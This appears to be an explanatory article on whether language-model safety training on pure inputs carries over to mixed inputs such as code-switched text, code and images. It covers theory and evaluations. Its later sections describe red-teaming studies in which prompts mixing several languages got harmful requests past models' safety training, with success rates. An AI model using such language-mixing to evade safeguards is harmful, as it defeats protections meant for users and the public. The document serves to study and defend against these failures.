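# Does safety training on single kinds of input carry over to mixed inputs?

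## Safety training and the kinds of mixed input

Developers train large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, often with images and sound added. It gains most of its abilities in this phase, but it does not yet reliably decline dangerous requests. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

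Most published material for safety work consists of plain questions and instructions in English. Users also switch languages mid-sentence, paste code under a question, and attach photographs and forms. A model that learned to behave safely on each kind of input separately may or may not do so when one input combines them. The evidence on this is easy to misread without shared terms.

### How safety training works

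Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer assembles pairs, each a prompt with a good answer, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the good answers more probable. For safety, some pairs join a harmful request to a refusal, and the rest join an ordinary request to a helpful reply. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the quantity that training minimises is a weighted sum:

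L = α · L(harmful requests, refusals) + (1 − α) · L(harmless requests, answers)

Each L on the right is large when the model gives the desired replies a low probability, and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on safety and may make the model less useful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on experiments from 2023, reports a rule of thumb that if about 5% of the pairs are refusals, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Such a small share requires little data, but it also means that the training covers harmful requests in far fewer forms than ordinary ones. Adding more refusals has a drawback too, because excessive safety tuning leads models to refuse safe prompts, as *RISA* (2026) recounts.

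Preference training instead uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". Human raters often make the choice. Anthropic, for example, uses crowd workers to select preferred answers, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI trained InstructGPT using a reward model, a second model that learns from such comparisons to score any answer. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the main model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards answers that scored well. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built a DPO dataset for twelve European languages, with more than 4,000 pairs in each.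 For unsafe prompts, the chosen answer is always a refusal, and the rejected one comes from a model altered to remove its tendency to refuse.

Some developers now reward safe, helpful answers as well as refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. A reward model scores each answer for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. A thorough answer that severely violates the policy gets 1 × 0 = 0. To illustrate other cases with invented figures, a curt refusal might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a general explanation without the dangerous details might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A model trained this way can therefore decline part of a request and still answer the rest.

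### Why the data is mostly English prose

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. Of these, 113 were entirely in English and ten entirely in Chinese, and 88 consisted of open-ended, chat-style questions and instructions. The review is indirect evidence about training, because 112 of the datasets were meant for evaluation and developers may have broader private collections. It also excluded datasets for images, audio and code generation, so it cannot show how much safety data of those kinds exists.

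The imbalance between languages is partly historical. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that most safety methods were designed for English and rely on large annotated datasets, which most languages lack. These datasets can be translated, but some translation methods lose the harmful intent of the original request. Reusing older datasets adds to the imbalance. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the *SafetyPrompts* review, 34 drew wholly or partly on older ones. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found a significant gap in research even for languages with abundant text.

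Safety results in English are a poor guide to safety in other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found that for several models, attacks that failed in English succeeded after translation. Adapting the attacks to local culture exposed failures that translation alone did not reveal.

### Pure and mixed inputs

A pure input is of one kind throughout, meaning one language, one format or one modality (a channel such as text, image, audio or video). A mixed input combines parts of different kinds. The four examples below are all harmless and ordinary.

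- A cook types, "Can you suggest una receta fácil for Sunday lunch?" This is code-switching, the alternation between languages within one conversation, sentence or phrase.
- A beginner pastes a short Python function and asks in English why it returns the wrong average, which combines prose with code.
- Someone sends a photograph of a houseplant with yellow leaves and the question "Am I watering this too much?" A model that takes images and text together is a vision-language model.
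- A pupil uploads a worksheet and writes "please fill this in". The actual request, to explain why leaves change colour, is the third item on the sheet, so it sits nested inside a document.

In *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) reserve "code-switching" in its technical sense for changes of language between sentences and call blending within a clause "code-mixing". Here, "code-switching" covers both. They also note that mixing languages is the norm for millions of people on social media and messaging platforms. Hindi typed in Latin letters, which they class as transliteration, is a borderline case because it is a single language, but Hindi in that script may be rare in the training data.

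### Population mixtures and mixed inputs

A population mixture is a dataset that contains several kinds of input, but in which each input is of only one kind. The balanced training set of Krasnodębska and colleagues is an example. It has 34,668 prompts, 2,889 in each of twelve languages. While building it, they used a language-identification program to remove any question that was not in the expected language. A model trained on this set therefore gets examples in twelve languages but, by design, no questions that combine them.

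The words "multilingual" and "multimodal" can describe both population mixtures and mixed inputs, so a dataset's description often doesn't make clear which one it contains. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages and pooled the results into a figure for that population of languages, with no separate rate for sentences that combine two. By contrast, the image tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use disallowed requests that combine text and images, so every test item is a mixed input.

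Pooled results can hide large differences even among the pure inputs in a collection. On the test set of Krasnodębska and colleagues, an off-the-shelf version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 10.25% of harmful requests on average, but the rate was 0.60% in English and 34.55% in Latvian.

### Changes of form and harm from combination

Some mixtures change only the form of a request. A harmful question written half in German and half in English means the same as it would in either language alone, so it should get the same response. Safety training has, in a sense, already taught the model that response, but the model still needs to recognise the request in its mixed form.

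Other mixtures create a harm that neither part has. The question "How much of this should I give a toddler?" and a photograph of a bottle of cleaning fluid are each ordinary, but together they call for a warning. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, link this danger to fusion, the step at which a model combines its representations of text and image. They report that signals that look benign in isolation can trigger harmful behaviour once combined. Recognising familiar requests does not help here, since training on the separate parts correctly taught the model that each is fine. To handle such cases after training only on the parts, a model needs compositional generalization, meaning correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Whether that is possible depends on formal conditions about how the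 parts interact.

Inputs of a single modality can also be harmful in combination. OpenAI tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, although the conversation as a whole can. Combining inputs can also make one of them less concerning. A photograph of a kitchen knife may look alarming beside some questions, but not beside a question about how to sharpen it.

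### Unsafe answers, needless refusals and comprehension

The unsafe-response rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Neither rate means much alone. As an example, suppose a researcher gives three imaginary models the same test. Each model gets 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all mixed inputs, and the researcher separately checks whether it understands them by asking it to paraphrase them.

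| Invented model | Harmful answers to 100 harmful requests | Refusals of 100 harmless requests | Harmful requests understood, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 98 |
| B | 4 | 55 | 97 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 20 |

All three models have an unsafe-response rate of 4%. Model A's safety training has carried over well. Model B declines more than half of the harmless requests, so its low rate may come from a tendency to refuse anything in an unfamiliar format. Model C fails to understand most of the requests. If its four harmful answers all came from the 20 requests it understood, its unsafe-response rate on those is 20%, and a later version that reads mixed inputs better could be more dangerous.

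Real evaluations run into each of these problems. According to *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), free-form answers in poorly supported languages are unstable, which often makes it hard to separate safety failures from basic grammatical failures. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found less relevant answers in languages with little training data. Anthropic reported that in cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses harmless prompts that sound sensitive and measures how often a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) prefers the reply of a model without safety training. By this measure, safety training reduced usefulness more in most non-English languages than in English. In many of those languages, it also added less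 protection.

Developers increasingly publish both unsafe-response and over-refusal rates. In Anthropic's single-turn tests without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 had an unsafe-response rate of 5.33% and no over-refusals. With claude.ai's safety instructions, the unsafe-response rate fell to 0.47% and the over-refusal rate rose to 0.34%. The drop in unsafe responses outweighs the rise in over-refusals, but readers need both rates to judge this.

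### Mismatched generalization

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the field's usual explanation of why safety training fails on unfamiliar inputs. Pretraining covers more data, and more varied data, than safety training, so a model can learn to read and act on a form of input in which it was never taught to refuse. They called this "mismatched generalization" and designed requests in forms that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow but that safety training had probably not covered. Together with attacks that exploited conflicts between a model's training objectives, these requests succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they evaluated. They argued that the mismatch might get worse in larger models unless safety training also became broader.

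The models Wei and colleagues tested are long obsolete, and their explanation was partly inference because they could not inspect the training data. Many of their examples also put the whole request into one unusual form, which makes them pure inputs. The idea extends to mixed inputs because safety training can cover each part well without covering the combination. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Twelve languages make 66 pairs, even without counting which language comes first or which contains the sensitive word. Capability training keeps broadening as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists text, images, video and audio among the private data the company obtained from third parties.

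Two papers on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, report different results. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models imitated either a safe or an unsafe teacher. They learned the training tasks about equally well from both, but safe behaviour was considerably harder to generalize to new tasks. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents learned to respect a single overall allowance, similar to a spending limit. They then committed fewer violations when the permission was worded in new ways, and even when each account had its own limit. A gap in training coverage therefore makes failure possible, but how often failure follows has to be measured.

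### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish that carry-over must happen, or cannot, under stated assumptions. It cannot tell anyone whether a particular model meets them.

Tests of finished models are the most direct evidence about the systems people use, but they often can't explain the results. Developers rarely publish their safety data in full, so a model that handles mixed inputs well may have generalized from pure ones or may have trained on those exact mixtures. It is also hard to predict from good results how a model will behave in untested situations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues generally that predicting a complex model's behaviour takes extensive evidence from varied situations, and that a few strong deviations can change the overall verdict on safety. OpenAI gave a similar caution about its alignment tests of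 GPT-6 Astra, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Controlled experiments help explain differences between models by comparing models trained to differ in only one respect. Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completions, and also compared the products o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The matched pair isolates the effect of the training method, while the products are more realistic but also differ in architecture, data and ability. An equivalent experiment on mixed inputs would control exactly which kinds and combinations of input appear in training. Controlled experiments are usually small. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for example, compares three training methods on the same 20,000 prompts, using models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Results can also depend on the starting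 model. Krasnodębska and colleagues began with models that had been safety-trained and then had their refusals removed by editing the weights, so some of the transfer they measured between languages may be recovery of old behaviour.

Researchers can measure a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They often look for the refusal direction, a pattern in those numbers that leads the model to decline when it is strongly present. They estimate it from the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. These measurements can distinguish a model that fails to detect the harm in a mixed input from one that detects it and answers anyway, which behaviour alone can't show. They require access to the weights, so *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) analyses the activations of open models only and compares GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku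 4.5 by their behaviour. Even with access, a correlation between activations and behaviour doesn't establish the cause unless altering the activations also changes the behaviour.

Guard models are separate classifiers that screen inputs or outputs for harm. They need their own tests because a product may rely on one to catch harmful content that the main model lets through, and a guard model's score is weak evidence of how the main model would have responded. Researchers also use guard models to measure safety in experiments. Krasnodębska and colleagues labelled answers with two of them and used GPT-4o-mini when the two disagreed. If guard models misclassify mixed inputs, experiments that rely on them will report inaccurate unsafe-response rates.

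## Theory: when behaviour on the parts determines behaviour on the whole

For a population mixture, carry-over is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests in English and 3% of those in German. In a test where 70% of the requests are wholly English and 30% wholly German, its overall unsafe-response rate is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.6%

The same holds for any number of kinds. The rate on a population mixture is the average of the rates on the pure kinds, weighted by their shares, so it cannot exceed the rate on the worst kind. A developer who has measured each kind well can predict the rate on any such mixture, as long as the requests within each kind stay similar to those measured.

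This calculation does not cover requests that are half English and half German. Such requests almost never appear in a collection of pure English or pure German requests, so they almost never appear in a mixture of the two collections. If someone changed the model to comply with every harmful bilingual request, the figures of 1%, 3% and 1.6% would stay the same.

A simple inequality shows how much mixed input a test must contain before its result limits what can happen on mixed inputs. For each mixed input, divide its probability in real mixed use by its probability in the test, and let C be the largest such ratio. Then

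failure rate on mixed inputs ≤ C × failure rate in the test

If a representative sample of bilingual requests makes up 10% of the test, C is 10, and a rate of 1.6% on the test guarantees a rate of at most 16% on bilingual requests. If they make up 1%, C is 100 and the bound is 160%, which rules nothing out. If the test includes none, C is infinite. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this bound for tasks with several dependent steps, where C accumulates over the steps. It also shows that when a composed task leads to situations outside the training distribution, even perfect accuracy on the parts can't rule out failure on the whole.

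### Atom and compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a way to measure how far a test departs from the training data in its combinations alone. They break each example into atoms, the basic elements, and compounds, the ways in which the elements combine. A good test of composition keeps the atoms about equally frequent in training and test data and makes the compounds as different as possible. To compare the two sets, they use the Chernoff coefficient, where pₖ is the frequency of item k in training and qₖ its frequency in the test:

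C_α(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. Atom divergence is 1 − C₀.₅, computed on atoms, and compound divergence is 1 − C₀.₁, computed on compounds.

Suppose every request is a pair of clauses. Half the training requests are English–English and half are German–German, while every test request is English–German. Each language makes up half the clauses in both sets, so the atom divergence is 1 − (√(0.5 × 0.5) + √(0.5 × 0.5)) = 0. The sets share no compounds, so the compound divergence is 1, the maximum. If 1% of the training requests were English–German, the compound divergence would fall to 1 − 0.01^0.1 ≈ 0.37. With an exponent of 0.5, it would fall only to 0.9. Keysers and colleagues chose the low exponent because they thought it mattered more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it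 occurs.

They applied the measure to a dataset of questions that a model must translate into database queries. Three types of network, trained from scratch, scored above 95% on a random test sample. On tests with maximum compound divergence (about 0.7) and almost no atom divergence, each averaged below 20%, despite about 96,000 training examples. The measure also works for more than one modality. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) used it to divide a video dataset so that verbs and nouns were about as common in the training data as in the test data but were paired differently.

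Compound divergence describes a shift between training and test data better than it predicts how well a model will handle that shift. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trained small models to turn simple commands into actions and tested them on a verb they had hardly seen in use. The researchers kept the test fixed and added made-up verbs to the training data. This raised the compound divergence, because the training data now held many items absent from the test, but accuracy also rose, from 3% with ten added verbs to 93% with ninety in one series. They concluded that the notion is "too vague" to serve as a general method, since a high value can mean either that the test requires more generalization or that the training data supports it better. The measure also depends only on how often things occur, so for safety it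 can't distinguish an input that merely changes form from one that is harmful because of how its parts combine.

### An additive risk score

How a model copes with new combinations depends on how it combines the parts. The simplest rule is addition. Suppose a model computes

risk = a(image) + b(text)

and gives a warning when the risk is 1 or more. The earlier example of the cleaning fluid, extended to four cases, calls for this behaviour:

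| Photograph | "What is this?" | "How much of this should I give a toddler?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit juice | Answer | Answer |
| Cleaning fluid | Answer | Warn |

Suppose a model trains only on single parts, and a missing part adds nothing to the risk. The photograph of cleaning fluid and the question about the toddler should each get an ordinary answer when they appear alone, so a(fluid) and b(toddler) must both be below 1. If both are 0.3, the pair scores 0.6 and the model answers without a warning. If both are 0.6, the pair scores 1.2 and the model warns. Both models fit the training data perfectly, and no number of additional single-part examples can distinguish them.

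Training on combinations can teach an additive score to treat an input as unsafe only if both parts are present. Once the data includes the dangerous pair with a warning, the values for the fluid and the toddler question must add up to at least 1, while the other three cases must stay below 1. Values of 0.6 for the fluid, 0.6 for the toddler question and 0 for the rest meet both conditions.

It can't learn every pattern. Suppose a photograph shows one of two medicines, numbered 0 and 1, and the text names the one that a doctor prescribed. The request is safe when they match and dangerous when they differ, a pattern that logicians call exclusive-or. Write f(01) for the score when the photograph shows medicine 0 and the text names medicine 1, and so on. Then

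f(00) + f(11) = a(0) + b(0) + a(1) + b(1) = f(01) + f(10)

To pass both matching pairs, the model must score each below 1, so the left side is less than 2. To flag both mismatches, it must score each at 1 or more, so the right side is at least 2. The two sides are equal, so the model can't do both. Moving the threshold or adding more data doesn't change this.

A model can fit any table if it adds a third term, c(image, text), that takes a separate value for each pair. But training does not constrain that term for a pair it never included, so the model's behaviour on that pair is again undetermined.

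### Kernel models and unseen pairs

Real networks aren't limited to adding two scores. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, proved that a broad class of more flexible models nevertheless behaves additively on new pairs. The class consists of kernel models, which respond to a new input according to its similarity to each training example. The main assumption is that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For an input with two components, z₁ and z₂, the output on a training pair then has the form

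f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

and on a pair that never appeared in training it is only

f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

Such a model can memorize the four medicine cases, but the term that lets it do so disappears on any pair outside the training data. With three or more components, terms for partial combinations seen in training remain. If training included German questions about code and German questions about chemistry, a model could use what it learned from each pair on a German question about code for a chemistry experiment. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this property "conjunction-wise additivity". A model with this property cannot do some ordinary reasoning, such as concluding that A and C are equivalent because A matches B and B matches C.

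Under this theorem, a kernel model can miss harm that arises only from a combination. If we train the model to give a risk of 0 to each of the three safe cases in the cleaning-fluid table, it will generalize exactly as additivity requires and give the dangerous fourth case a risk of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 as well.

Even when the correct rule is additive, a model may apply it too weakly. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied a task in which each component has a hidden value and the model must output the sum. A kernel model fits the training pairs partly by learning the values and partly by memorizing the pairs, and the memorized part is no use on new ones. They call this a memorization leak. For training sets that contain every pair in which at least one component comes from a group of n values, the output on new pairs is the correct sum multiplied by

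n·S / (1 + (n − 2)·S)

Here S, at most 0.5, is the weight of each single component in the model's representation, and the rest of the weight goes to the pair as a whole. With S = 0.4, the factor is 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 for n = 1 and rises to 0.89 for n = 4. The formula assumes hidden values that average zero, so it doesn't apply directly to a risk score. But if a risk of 1.2 did shrink by a third, it would fall to 0.8, below the threshold for a warning.

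Lippl and Stachenfeld also found a shortcut bias. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the right answer. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted the answer for two thirds of the training data, and many kernel models relied on the context and failed every test case. Three types of image network did worse than chance on the same version. Safety data could contain a similar shortcut if most refusals follow requests in English prose and most requests with code or bilingual text get a helpful answer. A model could then predict the response from the form of the request alone.

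### Which unseen combinations the seen ones determine

Additivity restricts what a model can learn, but it also makes some extrapolation provable. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that each input x reflects several attributes, z₁ to z_m, and that its probability has the form

p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z)

Each "energy" E is low when the input fits that attribute's value, and Z scales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The energies can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as they combine by addition.

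Their running example is a set of bird photographs with two attributes, the type of bird and the background. Suppose training includes landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water. The missing group follows from the other three:

waterbird on land = landbird on land − landbird on water + waterbird on water

Mahajan and colleagues use the term "discrete affine hull" for the set of combinations that such sums can reach when the weights total 1. They proved that their method gives the correct probabilities for every combination in the hull, provided it fits the training groups perfectly and uses the right proportions for the test groups. They also proved that no such guarantee is possible outside the hull.

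To apply this to mixed inputs, let one attribute be whether a request is harmful and the other whether its form is pure or mixed. Safety training supplies harmful and harmless pure requests, and ordinary training supplies harmless mixed ones. Harmful mixed requests then lie in the hull. If the signs of harm are the same in both forms, a model could in principle learn to recognise harm in mixed inputs without any harmful mixed examples. The argument covers only changes of form. When the harm arises from combining the parts, it isn't a separate attribute with its own energy, so the assumption fails.

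Without any mixed examples the outlook is worse. Let the attributes be the language of the first half and the language of the second half. In every pure input the two are equal, and they stay equal in any weighted sum of pure inputs, so no mixed input lies in the hull of the pure ones, however many languages there are. One mixed combination changes this:

German–English = English–English + German–German − English–German

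By the same reasoning, 12 pure languages plus 11 well-chosen mixed pairs determine all 144 ordered pairs. The number of combinations needed still grows slowly when they are chosen at random. Mahajan and colleagues proved that, for m attributes with d values each and large d, 2c(md + d log d) random combinations are enough with probability above 1 − 1/c. With ten attributes of 100 values each and c = 10, that is about 29,000 combinations out of 10²⁰.

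The guarantee applies only to a special training method, which fits a classifier with additive terms and then corrects it for the missing groups. Ordinary training does much worse. Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from standard datasets and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing a group reduced this accuracy from 68.0% to 7.5% with ordinary training, while their method reached 58.7% with a group missing. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, it fell from 61.0% to 55.9% with ordinary training, while their method reached 67.9%.

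*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) gives a similar result for the representations inside a network. It considers image models that represent a combination as the sum of one vector for each part, such as "red" plus "square". If the vectors are also as independent of one another as possible, two combinations for each colour and each shape are enough to train a classifier that labels all the others correctly.

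Such a representation is hard to obtain. Networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch developed a strongly additive one only when training covered more than about 75% of the combinations. The proposition guarantees success from a few combinations only for a model that already has this structure, and these networks needed most of the combinations to acquire it. Pretraining may partly solve this. CLIP and DINOv2, image models pretrained on very large datasets, scored above 90% on some attributes in the two-combination test, but neither did so on all of them.

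### Coverage and scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that increasing data and model size leads standard networks to generalize to new combinations of familiar task components, as long as the training distribution "sufficiently covers the task space". More examples of the same combinations don't meet this condition. When Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the training images without adding combinations, accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on unseen ones. Moisio and colleagues found the same for sentence structure. Adding 60% more sentences of the existing types left accuracy on a new structure at about 2%, whereas more varied types raised it to 92%.

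Coverage can be expensive when a model must discover for itself which parts are interchangeable. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) analyses tasks that take two steps of lookup over a vocabulary of n symbols. In its theorem, a learner treats two fragments as equivalent once it has seen them behave alike in k contexts, and the number of training examples that suffices grows as n^c, where

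c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, so doubling the vocabulary requires almost five times as much data. Measured exponents for tasks with an extra computation were close to 2.4 and 2.6, and they depended more on the data than on the size or type of the network. The data requirement grows much faster here than the near-linear rate that Mahajan and colleagues proved, because their method starts with labels for every attribute and a guarantee that the energies add, and safety data seldom comes with either.

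### When mixed and pure inputs have similar representations

Carry-over may also follow if the model's internal representations of mixed and pure inputs are close enough. The usual measure of closeness between two distributions, M and P, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(M ‖ P) = Σ M(r) · ln(M(r) / P(r))

The KL divergence of M from P is 0 when the two distributions are identical and infinite when M includes something that P never produces. It is of little use here when applied to the inputs themselves. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on a model's error, and this bound grows with the KL divergence between test and training data. For combinations entirely absent from training, that divergence can be infinite, in which case the bound places no limit on the error.

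Different inputs can still produce similar internal representations. Suppose each harmful request in a set has a pure and a mixed version. Let P and M be the distributions of the model's internal representations for the pure and mixed versions, respectively, and let KL(M ‖ P) = d. For any behaviour that the model computes from the representation, such as declining, let u be its probability on the pure versions and v its probability on the mixed ones.

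First, reducing a representation to a yes-or-no outcome can't increase the KL divergence, so

v·ln(v/u) + (1 − v)·ln((1 − v)/(1 − u)) ≤ d

Second, the left side is at least 2(v − u)². To see this, hold v fixed and start from u = v, where both expressions are 0. As u moves away from v, the left side grows at the rate |u − v| / (u(1 − u)), while 2(v − u)² grows at the rate 4|u − v|. Since u(1 − u) is never more than ¼, the left side always grows at least as fast. Therefore 2(v − u)² ≤ d, which gives

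|v − u| ≤ √(d/2)

This is Pinsker's inequality, applied to a single behaviour. It limits the difference as follows:

| KL divergence d | Largest possible difference in any behaviour's probability |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.02 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 50 percentage points |
| 2 or more | 100 percentage points (no guarantee) |

If a model's unsafe-response rate is 1.6% on the pure versions, d = 0.02 guarantees a rate of at most 11.6% on the mixed ones. The inequality in the first step gives a tighter bound when the starting rate is low. Here it limits the mixed rate to about 4.7%.

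The bound does not assume additivity, but it requires the representation to contain everything that the behaviour depends on. In a language model, that means the activations at every position in the text, not only at the last word, since later layers use all of them. But a full representation almost certainly records which languages or formats the input contains, because a suitable reply depends on that information. Mixed and pure inputs are then easy to tell apart, so d is large and the bound guarantees nothing, even if the model refuses both equally often. The bound is useful mainly for a small part of the representation that determines refusal by itself, if researchers can find one by measurement.

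Close representations are also desirable only when the inputs call for the same response. If the photograph of cleaning fluid with the question about the toddler has nearly the same representation as a harmless pair, the inequality guarantees that the model will nearly always treat it as harmless.

### How far language models fit the assumptions

Large language models depart from these theories in ways that could help or hinder carry-over. Pretraining data includes a lot of code-switched text and prose mixed with code, so a combination missing from the safety data may still be common in pretraining. This makes it more plausible that the model already represents the parts separately, as the results of Mahajan and Uselis require. It doesn't show that safety training ties refusal to the representation of harm, and the failures of mismatched generalization suggest that training sometimes ties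 refusal to something narrower.

The kernel results apply better to light fine-tuning than to extensive training. Lippl and Stachenfeld cite evidence that kernel models describe fine-tuning accurately under some conditions, roughly when the internal representations change little. The additive limits may not hold for training that changes those representations substantially. Lippl and Stachenfeld didn't test language models, and their theory assumes a fixed list of components, whereas a real request has no agreed division into parts.

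Written reasoning is the largest departure. Yao and colleagues found that small transformers trained to give only final answers failed on new two-step combinations of facts, while those trained to write down the intermediate result almost always succeeded. Each step was familiar even though the sequence was new. Similarly, a model that restates a bilingual request in plain English before deciding how to respond turns a mixed input into a pure one. Restating helps less when the harm comes from combining the parts, because the model must still work out what they mean together.

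Experiments on language models suggest that post-training on separate parts often isn't enough for models to handle them in combination. He et al. found that reinforcement learning on single operations transferred poorly to sequences of them, whereas training on sequences transferred well to single operations. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, taught models to write short programs and found that two-step examples helped only if no one-step program could produce the same results. Both studies concern skills. Refusal may transfer more easily than executing a program because a model can refuse correctly after noticing one harmful part, but this advantage disappears when the harm exists only in the combination.

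## Tests of finished models: two or more languages in one prompt

Switching languages changes only the form of a harmful request, so safety training should carry over more easily to mixed-language prompts than to mixtures whose parts are harmful only when combined.

A fair test needs three versions of each request: one in English, one in the other language and one that mixes the two. Models are often less safe in the other language even when it appears alone. Several of the main studies compare the mixed version only with English, so it is unclear how much of any rise in unsafe answers comes from mixing and how much from the other language.

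### Red-teaming with up to ten languages in a prompt

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) took 315 harmful requests already available in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. They used GPT-4o to combine the versions of each request into one prompt that switched languages within the sentence. The combined prompts contained almost eight languages on average, and English made up about a fifth of the text. They tested ten models, querying the commercial ones in May and June 2024. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was unsafe, whether it contained a refusal phrase, and whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

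Yoo and colleagues list full results for six of the models. Averaged over those six, the rates are as follows:

| Version of the request | Unsafe answers | Answers with a refusal phrase | Requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2% | 97.5% | 92.8% |
| Chinese | 17.0% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Korean | 21.6% | 81.6% | 87.0% |
| Javanese | 26.0% | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| Up to ten languages mixed | 30.4% | 54.2% | 74.4% |

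The first two percentages in the English row add up to more than 100% because an answer can open with a refusal and then supply harmful details. The study's headline figure, 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, is hard to reconcile with these averages, which show the unsafe-response rate more than doubling.

Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception, giving unsafe answers to 1.3% of the English requests, 3.2% of the mixed ones and 13.4% of the Korean ones. Yoo and colleagues suspected that Anthropic had trained it on the original requests, most of which came from a dataset Anthropic had published. If so, that training carried over better to the mixed requests, in which English was the most common language, than to those in Korean alone.

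In *Multilingual Blending*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) mixed languages in both the question and the reply. They reported that harmful requests got past the safety training of GPT-3.5 in 67.23% of cases and of GPT-4o in 40.34%, far more often than in any single-language baseline. The GPT-4o rate is well above the 26% that Yoo and colleagues measured, but the studies aren't directly comparable because mixing languages in the reply is a second change to the task. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since the models they tested are several generations old.

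### Everyday mixtures of two languages

Many chatbot users write in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, imitated this kind of mixing with Hindi and nine other languages. Their prompts used the local language for the grammar and about 60% of the words, and English for the rest. They put 814 questions about widely recognised harms to three small open models, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

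Averaged over the ten languages, the unsafe-response rate rose from 9% for the English versions to 68% for the mixed ones on Phi-4B, from 18% to 72% on Mistral-7B and from 28% to 49% on Llama 3.1 8B. For Hindi–English prompts, the rates rose from 5% to 74%, 19% to 73% and 39% to 65% respectively. The comparison has no wholly Hindi version, so unsafe responses to a prompt that is 60% Hindi may be due to the Hindi rather than the mixing.

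Another 300 questions concerned locally sensitive subjects, such as caste in the Hindi set. On these, Llama and Mistral gave harmful answers about 75% of the time in English and about 85% of the time when the prompt mixed languages. Most of these failures would have occurred without mixing, because they came from gaps in the models' knowledge of local harms or in their training on them.

Banerjee and colleagues also estimated how strongly each word in a prompt influenced the answer. In one example, Mistral answered the English question safely and the Hindi–English version harmfully. The English word for the damage had an influence score of 0.92, while its Hindi counterpart scored 0.33. This is consistent with the model overlooking the harm, but the same drop might occur in a sentence entirely in Hindi.

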